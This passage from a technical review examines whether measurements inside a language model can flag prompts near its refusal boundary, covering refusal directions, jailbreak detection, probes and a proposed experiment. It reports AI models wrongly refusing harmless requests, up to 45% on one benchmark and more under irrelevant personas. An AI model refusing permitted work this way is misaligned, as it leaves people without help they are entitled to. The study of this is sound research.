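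The definition is also a problem for refusal. Two wordings of the same apology can tie, which gives a height of zero even if the model always refuses. Conversely, a model can refuse with a single phrase of probability 0.5 and otherwise give one of many answers, each with probability 0.001. The height is then 39, although the prompt is exactly on the refusal boundary.

This also makes one of Liang and colleagues' results hard to interpret. On harmful prompts, the surface was lower and smoother for models after safety training, which they take as a sign of broad areas that favor refusal. But the surface would also be lower if a model had several equally likely ways to word a refusal. Grouping the replies into refusals and answers before comparing their total probabilities would solve the problem. With p as the total probability of the refusals, the height would become (log(p/(1 − p)))², which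 is zero exactly where p = ½.

### How models behave near the boundary

Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asked four models to predict whether they would refuse a request, then gave them the request in a new conversation. The 300 requests covered ten topics and five levels of harm, and each came in three wordings.

Claude Sonnet 4 predicted its behavior correctly for 91% of prompts at level 3 and 79% at level 4. It made 63 errors in 900 predictions, so only about five were at the other three levels, where it was 99% accurate. Level 3 was meant to be borderline, but only 0.3% of its requests led to refusals, compared with 57% at level 4. Requests that people consider borderline may therefore be far from a model's boundary between complying and refusing.

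Accuracy depended strongly on whether a model treated the three wordings alike:

| Share of wordings refused | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 93.8% | 98.8% | 96.4% | 68.7% |
| 20–40% | 75.0% | 77.8% | 66.0% | 55.6% |
| 60–80% | 75.0% | 78.8% | 69.1% | 66.7% |
| 80–100% | 100% | 96.5% | 95.8% | 98.9% |

Each request had three wordings, so the middle rows mostly contain requests that a model refused once or twice. Always guessing the more common outcome for each of these requests would be right 67% of the time. GPT-5.2 and Llama did no better than that on mixed requests, and the Claude models did slightly better.

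Gondil tested each request in three wordings with one reply each, so its refusal rate could only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. This mostly explains why almost no request had a rate between 40% and 60%, which Gondil takes as evidence that behavior is rarely ambiguous. Depending on the model, 18 to 75 of the 300 requests had mixed outcomes, some of which may be due to chance rather than wording.

Recent models still refuse some harmless requests, and the rate depends heavily on the test. In August 2026, Jordan tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on prompts from ten public collections. The models refused 0.4% to 2.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, an older collection, but 15% to 45% of those in the newer FalseReject. Jordan distinguished the models' own refusals from blocks by the providers' separate safety classifiers, and measurements inside the model can't predict those blocks.

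Jordan then sampled four more replies to every refused prompt outside the clearly harmful group. Out of about 7,000 prompts originally tested, between 9 and 144 per model produced both refusals and other replies. Most of these were still not near p = ½. The models had complied 42% of the time in the samples used to select the prompts, but only 23% of the time in new samples. Choosing prompts from a few noisy samples favors those that looked balanced by chance, so a test of region density should estimate p(x) from new replies.

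Whether a model refuses can depend more on what a prompt asks for than on its topic. Jordan took 265 borderline requests for something usable, such as instructions or a script, and rewrote them to ask for an explanation of the same topic. The model stopped refusing in 263 cases.

Irrelevant context can also change whether a model refuses. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, asked 16 open models to do harmless tasks, such as rating how offensive a text is. Qwen1.5-32B never refused the rating task on its own, but refused it 17% of the time when told to adopt a persona, such as a person of a certain religion or gender. Refusal rates also differ between model versions. With personas, Llama 2 13B refused the rating task 87% of the time and Llama 3.2 3B 0.1%, while refusals rose from 0.2% in Gemma 7B to 13% in Gemma 2 9B.

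### Is the boundary flat inside the model?

In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues proposed that a single direction in a model's internal space controls refusal. They computed this direction by subtracting the average vector for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them answer harmful ones.

The simplest explanation would be a flat boundary, where the model refuses when h·v exceeds some threshold, with v the direction and h the internal vector. A linear score can cross a threshold without bending, as g does at x = 0.5 in the first section. A flat refusal boundary therefore needs no extra region boundaries around it, so the count might not rise there.

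A direction can control refusal even when the boundary between refusing and complying is curved. Suppose a model refuses when a > 1 + b², where a and b are two coordinates of the internal vector. The boundary is a parabola, but setting a to zero always produces an answer, and raising a far enough always produces a refusal.

Howard and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They trained a linear classifier on the last prompt token's vector to predict whether the model would refuse when always picking the most likely token. In all seven models, the classifier scored a randomly chosen refused prompt higher than a randomly chosen answered one more than 99% of the time, so a flat boundary separates most prompts very well. But most prompts are probably far from the boundary, so small curves in it would hardly affect this result. Repeating the test on only borderline prompts would be more informative.

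Later work found more than one direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports several independent directions and "concept cones", sets of directions that all control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. The typical cosine between two of them was 0.4 to 0.6, or angles of about 53 to 66 degrees. But pushing the model along any of them led to the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

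Many working directions are compatible with a single flat boundary, because any direction that isn't parallel to it eventually crosses it. Independent mechanisms are different. If a model refuses whenever either of two scores, s₁ and s₂, is above zero, the boundary is where max(s₁, s₂) = 0. It has two flat pieces that meet at a corner. Since

max(s₁, s₂) = s₂ + ReLU(s₁ − s₂),

a network needs just one extra unit to compute this. That unit switches where s₁ = s₂, so its region boundary meets the refusal boundary only at the corner. Even with several mechanisms, most of the refusal boundary could have no extra region boundaries near it.

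*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) tested how many directions are needed to control refusal in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. One was enough for refusals that come from safety training, and several different directions worked about equally well. When an instruction told the model to refuse everything, even five directions didn't reliably control its refusals of harmless requests. This suggests that the two kinds of refusal work differently, but it doesn't show that either boundary is curved, since the method may have missed the right directions.

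The published case for a nonlinear boundary is weaker. *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models* (Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues, 2025) projected the internal vectors of six small models onto a few dimensions. Harmful and harmless prompts formed clearer clusters with two nonlinear methods, t-SNE and UMAP, than with a linear one. But these methods are designed to keep neighbors together, and a flat boundary can separate two clusters whatever their shape. The paper also compared harmful prompts with harmless ones, rather than refused prompts with answered ones. *Curveball Steering* (2026) finds that internal vectors often lie on curved surfaces, but a flat boundary can divide a curved surface too.

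For ordinary safety refusals, the evidence therefore favors a nearly flat boundary at the layers where researchers measured it, but the model's computation can still bend in earlier and later layers. Earlier layers have to turn many different harmful requests into similar vectors, so the boundary may be heavily folded in embedding space. Later layers may turn a gradual score into a sharp choice, which requires bends on either side of the boundary. This could explain why Shinkle and Heimersheim found more gate changes at output jumps in GPT-2 Large. How useful the count is as a warning may therefore depend on which layers it covers.

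### When the decision forms during reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they reply, and the decision to refuse can form during it. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, gave 1,946 prompts to four open reasoning models. For each prompt they generated five chains of thought, then sampled five replies from each. Replies to the same prompt varied much less when they followed the same chain of thought. In GPT-OSS-20B, the chain almost completely determined whether the model refused.

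If c is a chain of thought, the refusal probability is an average over all the chains the model might write:

p(x) = Σ P(c|x) × p(refuse|x, c).

Suppose half of the reasoning chains always lead to a refusal and the other half never do. Then p(x) = ½, so the prompt is on the refusal boundary, even though the outcome is certain once the model has written its reasoning.

Yamaguchi and colleagues located the decision by cutting off each reasoning chain after every sentence and having the model finish it ten times from each cut. They tested two of the models this way, using 32 prompts per model whose outcome depended strongly on the chain. The outcome became settled gradually in GPT-OSS-20B, but the first sentence often settled it in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which learned to reason by imitating a larger model.

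One prompt asked for help with identity theft. When the reasoning began "Okay, so someone is asking me", the model refused in all 15 runs. When it began "Okay, so I'm trying to figure out how someone might [commit the crime]", the model almost always complied. Both openings start with "Okay, so", so the tokens that determine whether the model refuses come after those two words. A measurement at the end of the prompt, just before the model writes "Okay", is taken before those tokens appear.

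Researchers could instead repeat the count during the reasoning, for example after each sentence. With 25 directions, a chain of 40 sentences would take 2,000 runs for the last token alone. The results would also describe only that one chain, and the model might write a different one the next time from the same prompt.

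## Can region measurements flag prompts where refusal could flip?

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have tested whether region density around a prompt predicts how easily a refusal turns into an answer. The study with the closest terminology, *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), splits a model's internal space into about 160 regions, but these are groups of similar prompts, each based on the internal vector of an example prompt. Gemma had 37 regions that contained only harmful prompts and refused every prompt in 23 of them. Llama had 91 such regions and refused every prompt in 52. These results don't show how many gates change sign near the refusal boundary.

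The closest evidence from actual region measurements is a detector of toxic text, which addresses a different question.

### A toxicity detector built from gates

The detector starts from the two gate statistics described earlier, the share of positive gates at each token and the distance to the nearest sign change. Balestriero and colleagues reduce these to seven numbers per layer. The example below uses a three-token text with shares of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4 and distances of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.11.

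| Feature | What it computes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | average share of positive gates | 0.40 |
| 2 | smallest share at any token | 0.30 |
| 3 | largest share at any token | 0.50 |
| 4 | standard deviation of the shares | 0.10 |
| 5 | smallest distance at any token | 0.02 |
| 6 | average distance | 0.06 |
| 7 | standard deviation of the distances | 0.046 |

Llama 2 7B has 32 layers with seven numbers each, so a text of any length becomes 224 numbers. None of them is a count of nearby region boundaries. In each layer, the first four numbers don't measure how close a boundary is, and the other three use only the boundary nearest to each token.

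In the main test, some of the toxic texts are toxic comments from Jigsaw, a set of Wikipedia comments that people rated for toxicity. The rest are 20,000 samples from the Pile, a large collection of code, legal texts, research papers and other writing, each with a toxic sentence inserted at a random position. The non-toxic texts include the same Pile samples without the insertion and general knowledge questions from a dataset called Dolly.

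A linear classifier trained on the 224 features reached an AUC of 99.18%. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-toxic one, so guessing gives 50%. Six existing toxicity classifiers scored between 65% and 82% on the same test. Computing the features took 0.061 seconds per text. A version that used only the first three layers took 0.005 seconds and reached an AUC of 94.68%.

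On Jigsaw alone, a classifier made of many small decision trees reached 99.88%, compared with 98.85% for the best entry in the original Jigsaw competition. It scored 99.99% on ordinary toxicity, one of Jigsaw's six categories. That is surprisingly high, because Balestriero and colleagues also found training comments with clearly wrong labels. If the test labels contain similar errors, a nearly perfect score means the classifier reproduced those errors too.

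The 99.18% may partly reflect where the texts came from rather than whether they were toxic. The main text lists harmless Jigsaw comments, which come from Wikipedia, among the non-toxic texts, but a caption in the appendix indicates that the toxicity tests left them out. Every Wikipedia comment in the test would then be toxic, so a classifier could do well just by recognizing Wikipedia comments. The features can do this well, since they picked out harmless Jigsaw comments with an AUC of 99.33% in a separate test with seven sources. When the toxicity test included the harmless Jigsaw comments, the AUC was 89.8%.

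The Pile samples are a fairer comparison because each appears with and without a toxic sentence. But inserting the sentence also lengthens and interrupts the text. A sentence about people in the middle of a computer program would stand out even if it were polite. Inserting harmless sentences in the same way would show how much of the result depends on toxicity.

Balestriero and colleagues also tested each of the seven features alone, but on recognizing sources rather than detecting toxicity. All seven worked well, though the smallest distance to a region boundary, the feature most similar to region density, was slightly less informative than the others.

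### Toxic text is usually not borderline

A model can always refuse a violent request and always agree to rate how offensive an insult is. Both prompts contain toxic content, but neither is near the refusal boundary. Harmless prompts can be close to it.

Harm labels are also a poor substitute for labels of whether a model refuses. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) collected replies from Llama-3.2-3B to 11,000 prompts. The model didn't refuse 37.3% of the harmful prompts and wrongly refused 1.2% of the harmless ones. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) therefore separately measures how well a linear probe inside a model can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones and how strongly the model's internal state supports a refusal.

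The toxicity detector also lacks the main advantage of a region count, which is that it needs no labels. The detector's seven features can be computed without labels, but the classifier that turns them into a warning must be trained on labelled texts. With a tenth of the Jigsaw training labels, a linear classifier averaged 86.3% across the six categories.

The detector does show that a few gate statistics from a single run carry a lot of information about a text. Researchers could reuse the same 224 features and train the classifier on measured refusal rates instead of toxicity labels. If the three distance features predicted how close a prompt's refusal rate is to ½ better than the four features based on shares, that would be some evidence for the hypothesis. The code is public, so this test would take little work.

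### The margin between two openings

A region count should also be compared with simpler signals. The most direct is the margin m, the score of complying openings minus the score of refusing ones. It is positive when the model favors answering, and a value near zero suggests a borderline prompt. Measuring m takes a single run because the model already computes these scores.

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) builds such a margin from 26 refusing words and phrases and 21 complying ones, such as "Certainly" and "Step 1". It breaks phrases into tokens and treats each token separately, so a "1" counts toward complying even without "Step" before it. The paper reports that its conclusions hold when the word lists change, but its margin can still be zero at a prompt that the model nearly always refuses. Researchers would have to sample replies to find the value of m at which the refusal probability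 is ½.

The choice of openings affects how well the measure separates refusals from answers. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* uses the log-probability of "I can't", which covers about 88% of Llama-3.2-3B's refusals, but its AUC for separating refused from answered prompts is only 76.4%. Longer lists also match ordinary answers. The list in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* includes "No," and "It is not recommended to", which can also start a helpful answer about whether something is safe.

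Using the log-probabilities of all possible first tokens removes the need to choose a list of tokens to check. *Do Stop Me Now* (Kainan and Zychlinski, 2025) compared each prompt's first-token log-probabilities with those of the three most similar labelled prompts. This sorted conversations into refusals, ordinary chat, greetings and thanks with at least 99.4% accuracy in three small models. Accuracy was 97.4% with GPT-4o, for which only the 20 most likely tokens are available.

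These cases were easy, however, because the refusal examples came from a collection of plainly harmful requests and most of the chat examples came from a collection of everyday instructions. The mistakes included instructions with something missing, such as "Translate the sentence below into Japanese" without any sentence, which ended up close to the refusals. The model can't do the task, so it starts its reply much as it starts a refusal. A margin near zero can therefore mean that the prompt is incomplete.

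A region count could add information about what surrounds the prompt. Two prompts can have the same margin while one is in a flat area and the other is on a steep slope toward refusal. But the gradient of the margin measures that slope more directly.

### Distance and steepness

Near a prompt x, a small shift δ changes the margin by about ∇m·δ. The shortest shift that brings the margin to zero follows the gradient and has length

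|m| / ‖∇m‖.

This is the same formula as the distance to a unit's boundary, with the margin in place of the unit's total. Computing it takes one forward and one backward pass.

The estimate is exact as long as the function is linear between the prompt and the flip. In the function g from the first section, the answer flips at x = 0.5. At x = 0.2 the value is −0.3 and the slope is 1, so the formula gives the correct distance of 0.3. At x = −0.1 the slope is zero and the estimate is infinite, although the flip is only 0.6 away. The estimate fails there because the region boundary at 0 lies between that point and the flip.

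Real prompts tend to lie on plateaus, where the output barely changes and the gradient is small, so the formula will often place the flip too far away. A region count could be most useful in these cases, because a high count would be a sign that the function may soon bend and that the estimate is unreliable. It wouldn't show whether the bend leads toward a flip or away from it.

Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, built a detector from the steepness of the refusal probability itself. It looks for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Their "refusal loss" is the probability that the model does not refuse. The detector works in two steps:

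1. Sample N replies and use keywords to find the refusals. If more than half of the replies are refusals, reject the prompt.
2. Otherwise, add the same small random vector to every token's embedding, sample N more replies, and see how much the share of refusals changes. Repeat this for P random vectors, combine the changes into an estimated gradient, and reject the prompt if the gradient's length exceeds a threshold.

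Hu and colleagues use ordinary prompts to set the detector's threshold, so that it rejects no more than a chosen share of them, such as 5%. On Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, the detector cut the average success rate of six kinds of jailbreak from 76.7% to 25.7%. This is the best published evidence that a model's behavior in a small neighborhood of a prompt can reveal something about safety that its usual reply does not.

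The refusal probability p tends to be steepest near the refusal boundary. If p depends on the margin through the usual S-shaped curve, p = 1/(1 + e^m), the length of its gradient is

p(1 − p) × ‖∇m‖.

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = ½ and 0.0475 at p = 0.05. So for the same slope in the margin, the refusal probability is about five times as steep at the boundary as at a prompt the model refuses 5% of the time.

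Sampling noise has a similar effect, which makes the detector's success harder to interpret. With N = 10 and p = ½, the difference between two estimated refusal rates has a standard error of 0.22, even if the shift in the embeddings changes nothing. This noise disappears at p = 0, so the estimated gradient will be longer for prompts with mixed replies, whatever the true slope. With N = 10 and P = 10, the detector uses up to 110 replies, so a fair baseline would be to sample 110 replies to the unchanged prompt. That might detect the same prompts without shifting any embeddings.

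A region count would take much less compute than this, because its 50 runs process only the prompt, or just the prompt's last token, and don't generate replies. If the count ranked prompts about as well as the steepness does, it could replace most of the sampling.

### Probes

Linear probes trained to detect malicious prompts can fail on datasets they weren't trained on. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to separate malicious from harmless prompts. Accuracy was nearly always above 98% on new prompts from the same datasets, but it fell sharply on other datasets. One probe, trained on the internal vectors of Llama-3.1-70B, detected just 0.5% of the malicious prompts in HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests.

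Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful part of each malicious prompt but kept the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The classifiers still labelled most of the edited prompts malicious, and their accuracy fell by 60 to 90 points. This showed that they had learned typical phrasings and trigger words. Simply counting words and short phrases usually gave over 95% accuracy on the original datasets, so the internal vectors had added little.

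Those classifiers were trained to recognize malicious prompts, but a probe trained on what the model does may be more useful. For factual questions that Llama sometimes declines to answer, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe for refusal beat the best predictor based on the prompt's text by 18 points on one dataset and 25 on another. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) measures ambiguity by how far a probe's score is from its threshold, and concludes that ambiguity near the boundary contributes both to answering harmful requests and to refusing harmless ones.

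Region counts could help most with kinds of requests missing from the probe's training data. They might also help if the refusal boundary is curved. *AlignTree* (2025) tries to capture that curvature by combining the usual refusal direction with nonlinear classifiers, trained on labeled data for every layer and several token positions. Region counts would need to outperform this method too.

### Resampling and asking the model

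Resampling measures the refusal probability directly, and often a few replies are enough. For Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1, Larsen found that a single reply matched the majority label of a larger sample 90.3% of the time, and three replies raised this to about 95%. But resampling the same prompt doesn't show how the model would respond to a different wording. A model can refuse a prompt in all 20 samples and still answer it after one word changes. A region count would be useful if it detected this sensitivity to wording.

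A region count would first have to outperform much simpler predictors. Larsen predicted which prompts get unstable replies from eight properties of the text, including word length, number of words and the presence of sensitive terms, and achieved an AUC of 73% without any access to the model. Stability also varied widely by topic, with unstable replies to 89% of the requests about copyrighted material, 22% of those about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. A region count would therefore look like a good detector in this dataset if it were merely higher for copyright requests.

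One can also ask the model to predict whether it will refuse and to rate its confidence in that prediction. In Gondil's experiment, which used a scale from 1 to 5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose 5 for 85% of its predictions, and 98.3% of those were correct. But GPT-5.2 also chose 5 for 80% of its wrong predictions, so low confidence would have flagged few of them.

### How many warnings would be right?

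Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if borderline prompts are rare. Suppose 2% of prompts are borderline, and a detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Out of 10,000 prompts, 200 are borderline and the detector flags 160 of those. It also flags 980 of the other 9,800, so only 160 of its 1,140 flags, or 14%, are correct.

This assumes a strong detector. If both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same spread, catching 80% at a 10% false alarm rate corresponds to an AUC of 93%, compared with the 73% Larsen got from the text alone.

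The share of correct flags depends heavily on how common borderline prompts are:

| Borderline prompts | 10% of the rest flagged | 1% of the rest flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14% of flags right | 62% of flags right |
| 0.2% | 1.6% of flags right | 14% of flags right |
| 0.02% | 0.16% of flags right | 1.6% of flags right |

In Jordan's tests, between 0.1% and 2% of the prompts outside the clearly harmful group got mixed replies, depending on the model. Jordan resampled only prompts that the model had refused the first time, so the true share for that collection is probably somewhat higher. But most of the collection came from datasets designed to provoke unnecessary refusals, so borderline prompts are probably much rarer in ordinary use, where people mostly ask for help with writing, code or homework.

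A detector can save work even if only 14% of the prompts it flags are borderline. Sampling 20 replies to each of the 10,000 prompts takes 200,000 replies, while sampling only the 1,140 flagged prompts takes 22,800 and finds 80% of the borderline ones. Blocking the flagged prompts would stop 160 borderline prompts, some of them harmless, but also 980 that aren't borderline. The margin and the probe can do the same preselection with less computation, so counting regions is useful only if it finds borderline prompts that they miss.

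### A decisive test

The test needs prompts that differ as little as possible except in how close they are to a flip. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero et al., 2026) provides a good start, with 1,539 held-out pairs of political prompts. Each pair shares a topic, but one prompt asks for something like targeted manipulation and the other for something a model should answer. The pairs come from prompts collected before the project controlled for length, so researchers would have to match lengths themselves. They should also add pairs from other topics that differ in only a word or two, like the bomb and bread prompts.

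Each prompt would have about ten rewordings that keep its meaning. The main outcome is the share of rewordings that flip the model's usual behavior. A flip between the two prompts of a pair isn't a sign of instability, because a model should refuse one and answer the other. It shows that the refusal boundary lies somewhere between them.

Researchers would then estimate each prompt's refusal rate from 20 replies. If a prompt's replies included both refusals and non-refusals, they would collect 100 new replies and base the final estimate on those alone. With 100 replies, the standard error is 0.05 when the true refusal rate is ½.

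The count should cover each layer separately, at the last token of the prompt and at the words that differ within a pair. Counts from the last layers may only repeat what the margin already shows. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* examines the layer at which refusal words become the top prediction in Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers. In saved refusals, "sorry" was never the top prediction before layer 22 and always was by layer 23. A count that rises only after that point would add little, but one that rises in the middle layers could provide new information. In reasoning models, the decision can form after the prompt ends. Kainan and Zychlinski insert an empty reasoning phase before measuring, and the same method would work here if the researchers also sampled all replies with an empty reasoning phase.

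Several other properties could raise or lower the count without any connection to refusal. Researchers should record each prompt's length, topic and perplexity (a measure of how unexpected the text is to the model), as well as the size of its internal vectors, which can change the count by itself. A regression can then test whether the count adds anything:

log(q / (1 − q)) = a + b₁|m| + b₂D + b₃S + controls + c × count.

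Here q is the probability that a rewording flips the outcome, D is the first-order distance |m|/‖∇m‖, and S is the distance of a refusal probe's score from its threshold. If the hypothesis is right, c should be positive. In practice, it matters more whether including the count improves predictions for topics the regression has not seen. Rewordings of the same prompt aren't independent, so uncertainty should be calculated over whole pairs or topics.

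López-Ávila and colleagues' models also allow a comparison on identical prompts, which holds length, topic and wording fixed. One version of Qwen3-8B refused 91.9% of the harmful prompts in the held-out pairs and 32.9% of the harmless ones. After training that included similar pairs, these figures were 87.7% and 4.2%. The refusal boundary had moved, so if region density follows it, the count should fall around prompts whose refusal rate moved away from ½ and rise around prompts whose rate moved toward it. A pretrained base model, which hasn't been trained to refuse, would be another useful control, because if the count marks the same prompts there, it can't depend on learned refusals.

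| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| At equal margin, distance and probe score, prompts with higher counts flip more often, including on new topics | strong evidence for the hypothesis |
| The count changes as predicted when training moves the refusal boundary | strong evidence that density follows the boundary |
| The count predicts flips, but not once the regression includes the margin | the count works but is unnecessary |
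| The count predicts flips only until the regression includes vector size or topic | evidence against using the count as a warning |
| The count is just as high around the same prompts in the pretrained base model | evidence that it measures something other than refusal |
| The count doesn't predict flips at any layer | evidence against the hypothesis, if a better measure of bending fails too |

The condition in the last row matters because Qwen3-8B and most other current models use gated units, whose sign changes only roughly show where the function bends. Researchers should therefore also measure how much the gradient of the margin changes across the same frame. If the gradient change predicts flips and the count doesn't, the idea behind the hypothesis would be right, but counting signs would be the wrong way to apply it.
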